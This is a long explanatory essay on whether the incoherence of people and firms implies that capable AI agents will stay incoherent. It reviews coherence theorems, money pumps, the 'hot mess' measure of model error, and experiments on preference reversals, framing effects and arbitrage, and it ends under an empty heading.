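# What incoherent people and organizations tell us about capable AI agents

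## What coherence means, and the argument from people and firms

In the study of decisions, coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one stable set of preferences or goals. Economists and philosophers developed the idea with people in mind. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI risk have also used it to predict how very capable machines will behave. They usually predict that such machines will be very coherent, meaning that each will pursue something like a single goal without undermining its own efforts.

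Google seems to have become less coherent as it became more capable, which counts against that prediction. When it had fewer than ten employees, its only product was a search engine, and its goal was easy to state. It now also sells phones, office software, computing capacity and advertising, and some of these efforts conflict. For example, it earns money from ads on other people's websites, but the AI-written summaries above its search results give users less reason to visit those websites. It is hard to name a goal that all of this serves, apart from something as loose as "make money". Yet Google can do far more today than it could when it was tiny.

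Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, suspects that smarter entities are normally less coherent. He writes that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and also "a hot mess". He also ran a small survey of how researchers rank animals, people, institutions and AI models, and the results fit his suspicion. If he is right, more capable machines will tend to be less coherent, which is the opposite of the usual prediction.

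### The argument, and what kind of argument it is

In the argument from people and firms to AI, "capable" refers only to how well an agent brings about outcomes that are hard to achieve in the world, regardless of how internally consistent the agent is.

1. People and firms are incoherent.
2. People and firms are highly capable.
3. So capability does not require full coherence.
4. So capable AI agents may stay incoherent.

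The AI agents in this report are language-model agents. Each one is a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) running in a loop with tools, notes and a task. On each pass, the model reads what has happened so far and picks the next action, such as running a command or sending a message, so it acts over many steps instead of answering once.

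The claims that people and firms are incoherent and that they are capable are observations. Psychologists can test choices for consistency, anyone can compare what a firm's divisions are doing, and nobody needs a theory of AI for either. That capability does not require full coherence then follows by logic alone, since one capable and incoherent agent is enough to refute the opposite view. But the refutation reaches only as far as the examples do. It covers the levels of capability that people and firms have actually attained, and it leaves open that some lesser degree of coherence is necessary. (A builder who forgot every ten minutes what he was building would not finish the house.)

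If "may" means only that a capable, incoherent AI agent is possible, the step to AI adds little to the previous claim and doesn't much help anyone planning for such agents. The more interesting reading is that capable AI agents will probably stay incoherent, as people and firms have. Unlike the previous claim, this is an inference by reference class, which uses known cases to predict an unknown one.

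An inference like that is only as good as the class it relies on. Suppose a sailor who knows a lot about fish sees a whale for the first time. He wrongly predicts that it has gills, because it is shaped like a fish and lives in the sea. Someone who knows that whales descend from land mammals would group them with cows and predict lungs. This grouping works better because whales and cows have lungs for the same reason, their shared ancestry, while whales only resemble fish. People and language-model agents both write emails and contradict themselves, but to belong in the same class they would also have to share whatever makes people incoherent and whatever lets people get things done anyway.

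One reader of Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected to Sohl-Dickstein on this ground, arguing that AI comes about very differently from humans and animals, so a trend among creatures need not continue among machines. A commenter raised a subtler problem with *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023), which takes the fact that no human or other animal has an unchangeable final goal as a sign that capable AI won't have one either. The commenter offered another explanation of that fact. Humans are the first species able to build an industrial civilization, and the first such species would still have the habits that suited its old environment. Its quickest route to a more coherent agent might be to build one rather than evolve into one. If so, we should expect humans to be incoherent whether or not coherent agents eventually prevail, which makes human incoherence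 fairly weak evidence about the eventual outcome.

Another argument that AI will be incoherent doesn't depend on a comparison with people. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a dynamical system, which traces a path through a space of possible states, and not by nature an optimizer, which makes steady progress towards a goal. Developers have to train it to act like an optimizer, and the number of constraints this takes often grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. The paper concludes that nobody should expect coherent optimizers without considerable effort. This argument has the right form, because it names a cause. But it is weaker than it sounds, because AI companies do put considerable effort into making agents that finish long tasks.

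### Four things called coherence

The argument needs "coherent" to mean the same thing in every line, and people use the word for at least four different properties.

The oldest meaning of coherence is having preferences that satisfy the axioms of choice theory. These preferences are between options, and an option may be a gamble over several outcomes.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one, or prefers the other, or is exactly indifferent between them.
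- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

The standard list has one more member, continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if its choices look like the maximization of expected utility. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces that notion with a coin. A bet that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility replaces the pounds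 with utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the known chances with the agent's own degrees of belief:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s \in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Here $S$ is the set of ways the world might be, $Cr(s)$ is how strongly the agent believes $s$ is the actual one, and $U(s_a)$ is the utility of what happens if the agent does $a$ in $s$. The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, as long as it chooses as if it did.

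The axioms presuppose invariance, which means that an option stays the same however someone describes it or asks about it. Descriptive invariance fails in a framing effect, as when a patient accepts an operation after hearing that 90% of patients survive it but refuses the same operation after hearing that 10% die from it. Procedural invariance fails in a preference reversal, as when someone chooses bet A over bet B but puts a higher price on B.

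Coherence can also mean pursuing one goal over time. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts whatever lies outside the central business. The company can waste most of its effort even if each executive is perfectly consistent and none schemes against the others. A person who keeps making the same resolution and dropping it is in a similar position. Having many goals is different. Someone who raises children, plays the cello and runs a bakery has no single purpose, but she doesn't keep undoing her earlier work.

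Hägele and colleagues measure the last property, giving the same answer on repeated tries. They run a model many times on the same task and split its average squared error into bias, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of the answers around that average.

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

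The ratio, which they call error incoherence, is 0 when the model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes are pure scatter. Take three imaginary models and a question whose right answer is 100:

| Answers given | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

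The model that is never off by more than 1 gets the worst possible score, the same as the model that is always off by 10. Hägele and colleagues designed the score this way because they want to know what errors look like, not how many there are. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous or useful. A critical reply, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a rock, which counts as extremely coherent because it does the same thing every time. A broken model that gives one answer to every question counts as extremely coherent for the same reason.

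An agent can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a program might trade fruit by three fixed rules: it prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It always makes the same choice between any two of them, however they are described. Its choices are therefore perfectly repeatable and invariant, but they violate transitivity. Conversely, someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee and picks one at random each morning satisfies every axiom, even though her choices vary from day to day.

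In the argument from people and firms, evidence about one property is therefore not necessarily evidence about another. If people in an experiment change their choice when the wording changes, that shows a failure of invariance. It doesn't show that they can't pursue a goal for thirty years, much less that a language model will answer differently on its next try.

### The money pump

The fruit trader is also the standard example for the other side, and AI Impacts uses the same three fruits. Suppose the program will pay 10 cents to swap any fruit for one it prefers, and that it starts with an apple and a dollar. It pays 10 cents each time to swap the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, which leaves it with an apple and 70 cents. After two more rounds it has an apple and 10 cents. This is called a money pump. The agent agrees to every trade, but ends up with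 the fruit it started with and less money than if it had made no trades.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses a similar circle of preferences, among pizza toppings, to help explain why one would by default think about advanced AI in terms of probability and expected utility. The argument is that losing money for nothing is a defect by the agent's own standards, and that whatever makes an agent more capable should tend to remove such defects. A superhuman system should also be able to spot any inconsistency in itself that a human could spot, so it should at least look coherent to us.

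Bales breaks this argument into three premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of the axioms can be money-pumped. The second is that highly capable AI will not be exploitable in this way, because developers will work hard to make it competent and exploitability would make it less competent. Together, these two premises imply that the AI will act as if it maximized expected utility. The third is that knowing this helps us predict what the AI will do, since the conclusion would otherwise be useless even if true.

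This argument doesn't require people to be coherent. Someone who accepts it can grant that people and firms are capable and incoherent, and say that they would be even more capable without the losses their inconsistencies cause. The disagreement is about whether agents become more or less coherent as they become more capable.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, disputes the usefulness of the conclusion. Saying that an AI maximizes some utility function rules out no behaviour, because such a function can be constructed for any agent. An agent's policy specifies the action it would take after every possible history. Let $U(h,a)$ equal 1 if the policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible, so it maximizes this function perfectly. This is true even of a robot that only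 twitches. The fruit trader also maximizes a utility function if that function ranks the history "apple, quince, pear, apple, 30 cents poorer" above all the others, in which case the pump gives the trader the outcome it most prefers.

The usual answer is that nobody expects an AI to have preferences like those. Developers grade their systems on results, and a system that wastes resources going in circles gets worse results. That seems right, and Shah himself agrees that no one would build the twitching robot. But the argument then rests on how people train AI rather than on the mathematics of choice. The money pump works only if the agent cares about where it ends up, in this case about fruit and cents, and training is the reason to expect that it does.

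Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no such way. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) finds that none of the cited theorems shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result links the axioms to expected utility and doesn't address exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem also involves dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The remaining arguments, money pumps, need assumptions that may be false.

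His main example concerns completeness. Offer someone a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and suppose they prefer neither. Add a dollar to the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the dollar would settle it, but quite possibly it doesn't, and then they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such an agent looks exploitable. It might give up the egg for the album, and then give up the album for the egg minus a dollar. But its preferences never force it to make both swaps, and it can protect itself with a simple policy: never choose an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this blocks every money pump for completeness. He also shows that it never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards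 from them. Real agents mostly don't know which trades are coming, and this is where the proof is most open to attack. (The same policy would stop the fruit trader after a single swap, but only by making it refuse a pear that it prefers to the quince in its hand. Circular preferences are a real defect in a way that gaps may not be.)

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave, and he finds the gap in the argument for continuity instead. At most, an agent that violates continuity has been shown to pay a fixed penny to avoid a risk of some bad outcome, however tiny the risk. That may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) concerns Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of assuming them.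 Under his axioms, a dominated act usually ties in expected utility with some act that dominates it, so an agent that obeys the axioms perfectly can still choose a dominated act.

So the opposing argument gives a reason to expect some pressure toward coherence, at least on agents that care about outcomes and have some circular preferences, but it doesn't prove that capable agents must be coherent. AI Impacts reaches about the same conclusion, and adds that the pressure could be so weak that it is often irrelevant. The fruit trader loses its 90 cents only if someone offers it the right fruit in the right order nine times in a row and it never notices. How often anything like that happens is an empirical question, and experimenters have tried such trades on people.

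## Preference reversals and framing effects in people

Around 1970, two psychologists in Oregon asked students to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*). The price was supposed to be the sum of money that a student found exactly as good as the bet, so students with stable preferences would have put the higher price on the bet they chose. Most students did the opposite at least some of the time. These preference reversals were failures of procedural invariance. At the end of the experiment, the psychologists tried a money pump on students.

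### The bets and the interview

Each pair consisted of a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. In the most careful of the three experiments, 14 students came in one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each student made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, which was binding, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers.

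To price a bet, the student imagined that he owned it and stated the lowest price he would sell it for. The roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he received the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played the bet. Under this rule, he does best by stating his true minimum price. Suppose a bet is worth 400 points to him. If he asks for 500, he will miss an offer of 450, which he would rather have than the bet. If he asks for 300, he may have to sell for 350, which is less than the bet is worth to him.

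One pair looked like this:

- Bet A, the long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150.
- Bet B, the safe bet: a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100.

On average, the two bets pay almost the same:

$$EV(A)=\tfrac{11}{36}\times 1600-\tfrac{25}{36}\times 150\approx 385$$

$$EV(B)=\tfrac{35}{36}\times 400-\tfrac{1}{36}\times 100\approx 386$$

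One student chose B all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of his interview, in which Lichtenstein led him through a series of trades. He agreed to buy A from her for 550 points, his own price, and then to swap it for B, which he liked better. She then bought B back for 401 points, one more than his price for it, which left him with neither bet and 149 fewer points than he started with.

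He saw the problem before she had finished and laughed about it, but he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. Matching his choice would have meant pricing A at 399 or less, which seemed too low to him, and he was sure he would be happier playing B. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students in this way. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

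(These trades took place only in conversation. How much people lose when someone really trades against them is a separate question.)

### Reversals in a casino and with economists watching

To test whether the reversals came from students being careless with small sums, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and players bought chips with their own money. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including seven who worked as dealers. Most players valued their chips at only 5 cents, though one lost $82.75.

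The table shows how often people reversed in each direction. The first percentage column covers only the occasions when someone chose the safe bet, and the second only those when someone chose the long shot.

| Who took part | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
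| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, real bets, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

Casino players reversed their preferences about as often as students betting imaginary money. The effect was weakest when students stated what they would pay for a bet rather than what they would sell it for. On average, students selling the long shots asked $3.56 more than the expected value, while students buying them offered 4 cents less.

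The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, and gamblers were especially keen to get rid of those with a small chance of a large loss. In 76% of the cases where they chose such a bet over one with a large chance of a small loss, they put the worse price on the bet they had chosen. The opposite reversal occurred 20% of the time. This rules out the explanation that gamblers ask high prices simply because they enjoy playing and want to keep their bets, since they would then have priced the bad bets too favourably as well.

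Grether and Plott (1979, reprinted 2012) brought the finding to economists in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They had expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate or at least reduce it. Among people who chose the safe bet, the reversal rate was 56% without real stakes and 70% with them. Fewer people chose the safe bet when the stakes were real, so the second percentage has a smaller base. These reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups, so real stakes didn't improve consistency, though they probably didn't reduce it either.

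### Why prices and choices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win, because the price is also an amount of money. They then adjust downwards for the chance of not winning and for what they might lose, but crudely and usually by too little. The resulting error is small for a safe bet, which needs hardly any adjustment, but a long shot needs a large one and ends up overpriced. When choosing, people have no such starting point. They can compare the bets feature by feature, and a near-certain win looks very good beside a one-in-three chance.

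The student in the interview described something close to this. He defended his 550 points for A by saying he had about a one-third chance of winning, and a third of 1,600 is 533. The calculation is reasonable except that it omits the possible loss, which lowers the expected value by 104 points. For B he started at 400 and stayed there. He said he would have gone higher, but 400 was the most the bet could pay. But when choosing between the two bets, he wanted "the sure thing".

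The experiment with buying prices provides more systematic evidence from 49 pairs of bets. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students priced the long shot above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the number choosing it hardly changed. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it had the smaller one, but their prices showed no such difference. It is hard to see how one set of preferences could produce both patterns.

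There is another possibility, which is that people price the bets accurately but have circular preferences, like the fruit trader. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated the two explanations by adding a sure sum that lay between a person's two prices. For the student in the interview this could be 450 points. His prices imply that he likes A better than 450 points and 450 points better than B. If he also has to choose between the sure sum and each bet, his answers show where the fault lies:

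| A or the sure sum? | B or the sure sum? | What this means | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sure sum | prices match choices, so preferences are circular | 10% |
| sure sum | sure sum | A's price was too high | 66% |
| A | B | B's price was too low | 6% |
| sure sum | B | both prices were wrong | 18% |

(With these particular bets nobody should choose B over 450 points, because B never pays more than 400. With other bets it can be a reasonable choice.)

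Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that more than four fifths of their participants' preference reversals involved an inflated price for the long shot, and that circular preferences explained only a tenth. So people who reverse usually aren't much like the fruit trader, whose choices conflict with each other. Their choices mostly fit together but conflict with their prices.

In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) point out a weakness in the experiment. Participants' earnings depended only on which bet they priced higher, not on how high the prices were, so they had little reason to price the bets accurately. Loomes and Pogrebna ran a new experiment in which the prices themselves affected earnings. Its 184 participants considered a long shot with a 25% chance of £50 and a safe bet with an 80% chance of £12. They chose between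 each bet and various sure sums, four times for every sum, so that Loomes and Pogrebna could infer how much each participant valued each bet. Participants also stated a value for each bet directly, four times.

| Average value | Inferred from choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Safe bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |

The participants valued the long shot at almost three times what their own choices implied, but overstated the value of the safe bet by only 8%. Nearly half of them valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times they had to pick between the two. The student in Oregon did the same when he asked for 550 points.

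However, the results are some evidence against the original explanation that people start from the prize and adjust too little. Participants stated their values by moving a slider that always began at zero, so the prize was not literally their starting point. And if each person had a habit of adjusting too little from the prize, those who overvalued long shots most should also have overvalued safe bets most, but this pattern was weak. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that stating a value and making a choice are different mental processes, and they admit that they have no model of the first.

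Part of the difference probably comes from the units, because people who have to answer in money may give too much weight to the amounts of money in the bet. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested this with 60 people. In the traditional version, participants stated the sum of money they found as good as a bet. In the new version, they received a sum of money and stated what chance of winning a prize would be equally good. The usual kind of reversal occurred in 45% of the possible cases in the traditional version and 17% in the new one.

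Answering in probabilities made the participants' valuations more like their choices without making either of them better. Participants broke a very basic rule more often when they answered this way, by ranking a bet above another that was better in one respect and worse in none. A person can therefore pass a test of procedural invariance for reasons unrelated to how sensible their preferences are.

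### How much of it is noise

People often give different answers to the same question on different occasions. This inconsistency must cause some preference reversals, and researchers disagree about how many.

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered the simplest version of this idea. Suppose that the chance of truly preferring the safe bet is $p$, and that people report the opposite of their preference with probability $r$ when choosing and $s$ when pricing. The two kinds of reversal then have these probabilities:

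$$P(\text{choose safe, price long shot higher})=p(1-r)s+(1-p)r(1-s)$$

$$P(\text{choose long shot, price safe higher})=pr(1-s)+(1-p)(1-r)s$$

Solving for $p$ with the actual data requires $p(1-p)$ to be about 0.3 in each experiment, which is impossible because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. The closest the model can get is $p=0.5$, which makes the two expressions equal, so both kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, however, 42.5% of all responses were reversals of the usual kind and 3.1% were of the opposite kind.

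That rules out noise that is the same for every bet, but real noise may be greater for some bets than for others. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, 100 people are, on average, indifferent between a long shot, a safe bet and a sum of money, but their opinion of the long shot wavers more. If the sum is increased a little, each person might still prefer the long shot to the money with probability 0.27 on any one occasion, but the safe bet to the money with probability only 0.07. They choose between the two bets at random. The chance of preferring the long shot to the money, the money to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.126. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 0.026. An experimenter would see about 13 people choose in the first cycle and 3 in the opposite one, and might well wrongly conclude that their underlying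 preferences were circular.

Collins and James fitted a more developed model of this kind to their data. It accounted fairly well for the reversals that remained when people answered in probabilities. For answers in money, it predicted that each type of reversal would occur in about 20% of the possible cases, but the observed rates were 45% and 3%. They conclude that explaining the effect requires both noise and the units of the answer.

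O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping challenge in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They point out that the usual test assumes choices and prices are equally noisy. Suppose everyone mildly prefers the safe bet. If choices are noisier than prices, perhaps 60% of people will choose it and 90% will price it higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Under fairly standard assumptions (errors and tastes are both symmetric, and unrelated to each other), stable preferences rule out a more specific pattern, in which most people choose one bet while most people price the other higher.

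O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. They found opposite majorities in 45% of the experiments, but only 20% showed a pattern too strong to attribute to chance in who took part. The other 80% are compatible with stable preferences plus noise.

This compatibility is weaker evidence for stable preferences than it may seem because the test is lenient, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge. They also had richer data, in which the same people made choices and stated values for many related options. Assuming that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in roughly 80% of 84 sets of comparisons. However, the effect did not consistently run in its usual direction. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when stating values in the other half.

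Random error can't easily explain the results of Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment. Participants picked the safe bet in 80% of their choices between the two bets, but 85% of them valued the long shot more highly. Taking the median of each person's four stated values should remove most of the random error, but 117 people still showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values from choices instead, only 12 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite.

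The classic reversal seems to be real and large for the kind of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic designed to produce it, but it is little evidence of how large the disagreement is for other options, or even which way it goes. Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński (2023) found in *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference* that correctly remembering one's earlier choice can reduce reversals.

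The large reversals are also very repeatable. The values people stated for two similar long shots had a correlation of 0.92. On the measure that Hägele and colleagues apply to language models, a bias that someone repeats every time counts as coherent. A person can be quite consistent in both pricing and choosing, and the incoherence appears only when their prices are compared with their choices.

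### The disease problem

In preference reversals the question changes. In framing effects only the description does, so they violate descriptive invariance.

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program. Both groups had the same options, because if 200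 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters less to them than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains, while "die" sets it at zero deaths, so victims count as losses.

A made-up rule shows how this reverses the choice. Suppose the value of saving $n$ lives is $\sqrt{n}$ and the value of losing them is $-\sqrt{n}$. The two programs then come out as follows:

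| Description | Certain program | Risky program | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 | certain |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3 | risky |

Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 600 doesn't feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain. People may also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, but that doesn't cause the switch. If losses counted double, both options in the loss version would feel twice as bad, and people would still choose the risky program.

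Other psychologists explain these effects through attention and memory. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, by Composto, Duncan and colleagues, reviews the theory that people build a preference by asking themselves for reasons one after another. The reasons they look for first make later ones harder to recall. A description that mentions survivors may lead people to look first for reasons to protect those survivors. Both explanations predict that wording will matter, so the disease problem alone can't decide between them.

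The framing effect is real but smaller than in the first study. Psychologists often compare effects by Cohen's d, a standardized difference on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The original study of the disease problem found a d of about 1.1. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found a d of about 0.6, or roughly 64% of people choosing the certain program under one description and 36% under the other. In *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, Anton Kühberger (1998) combined 136 papers on many kinds of risky choices and found an average d of about 0.3.

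These are averages over groups, and most participants saw only one version. An effect of 0.6 doesn't mean that most people would change their answer if someone reworded the question. In the example with 64% and 36%, the wording may have changed the answers of as few as 28 people in every 100.

### Framing among experts

Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, tested whether wording affects the choices of physicians, who make treatment decisions for a living, as well as those of business students and patients. Some participants read survival figures for two lung cancer treatments. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years. Surgery is therefore riskier at first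 but better in the long run. Other participants read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 of 100 people die during surgery and none during radiation.

Among the physicians, 16% preferred radiation when they read about survivors and 50% when they read about deaths. The effect was no smaller for them than for the patients. Going from no deaths to 10 seems to make a stronger impression than going from 100 survivors to 90.

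Philosophers are a better test of whether reflection helps than physicians, who may know a great deal about cancer without having thought much about framing. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem. The wording affected them at least as much as it affected other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects or who claimed expertise on the issue in question.

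The people in these studies made hypothetical decisions alone, whereas a hospital has other ways to catch a mistake. But the results are evidence against the idea that people become invariant simply by getting better at their subject, because the physicians and philosophers were presumably very capable at their work and still failed the test.

### When the wording carries information

All of this assumes that a rational person would ignore the wording. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie dispute this in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). In one experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. When the experimenter then asked for the "half-empty" cup, they tended to hand over the one that had been full. Both cups held the same amount of water, but the phrase carried information about where the water had been.

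Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Suppose a surgeon says that 10% of patients die in an operation. She may have put it this way because most operations of the kind are safer, while a colleague who says that 90% survive may be thinking of worse ones. A patient who is more worried by the first description is responding to a real clue, and if he knows little about surgery, it would be unwise to ignore it.

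A related complaint about the disease problem is that its descriptions aren't fully equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, whereas the description of the risky program covers everyone. Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou (2024) therefore compared 81 combinations of partial and complete descriptions. What the descriptions included made a large difference to people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) replicated and extended that work. Incomplete descriptions therefore explain only part of the framing effect.

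Sher and McKenzie's objection is harder to rule out by experiment, since someone chose the wording of even a complete description. But it implies that if people respond to wording because they take it as a clue, they should stop when they have better information or know that the choice of words means nothing. A physician who already knows how dangerous lung surgery is learns very little from a researcher who writes "10 die" instead of "90 live". A philosopher who has read about the disease problem knows that experimenters assign the wording arbitrarily. Yet the effect was no smaller in either group. Responding to the frame can be sensible for a patient with nothing else to go on, but for these experts it looks much more like a real failure of invariance.

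## What inconsistency costs people

Psychologists have documented many inconsistent choices but have rarely checked whether this inconsistency left people worse off. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for studies that had. They found 107 articles that might bear on money pumps, but none described anyone being repeatedly exploited through circular preferences. Of another 1,036 articles on preference reversals and procedural invariance, four tested whether reversals left people worse off. For framing effects, the closest evidence came from negotiation experiments in which the wording affected how many deals business students closed, and sometimes their course grades.

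They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. Respondents mentioned ten studies, only one of which seemed relevant enough to examine further. In that study, people bet as if two events happening together were more likely than one of them happening at all, which is impossible. The bets were imaginary, but an older experiment with real payoffs had a similar result.

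Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of costs doesn't show that there are none. Perhaps most researchers thought the costs were too obvious to test, in which case nobody knows how large they are. Or some researchers may have tested for costs, found none and been unable to publish the result, in which case the costs are probably small. The articles that never tested for costs can't settle this, so it makes sense to look more closely at the four that did.

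### When someone trades against people

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, carried out the kind of trades that Lichtenstein had only talked through with the student in Oregon. Whenever a participant's choices and prices conflicted, the experimenters put him through a cycle of trades that lost him money. This is arbitrage, trading against someone's inconsistent prices or choices for a sure gain. In a group with no limit on trades, reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. With a limit of two trades, they fell from 39 to 5.

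All but one of the other experiments had similar results. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001), the reversal rate started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5% after nine. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 people were still reversing after three rounds. The exception is a 1985 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, where reversals were already rare and arbitrage didn't make them rarer. But it did cut the average cost of a reversal by 39%, so these participants stayed inconsistent but became harder to exploit.

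It is not very surprising that people stop giving answers that lose them money within minutes, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) remark in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. They are more interested in whether the lesson carries over to new questions, and it seems to. Chu and Chu's participants also learned to avoid reversals with bets they hadn't seen before. Cherry and colleagues found the same for imaginary choices between experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could trade against the participants at all. Cherry and Shogren even got the effect by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. The main change was that people stopped overpricing the long shots so much. (All of this depends on people remembering the lesson, which an AI agent may not do.)

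Reversals were expensive in the first rounds of the arbitrage experiments, which is presumably why people gave them up. The experiments therefore don't show that reversals are cheap.

### When nobody does

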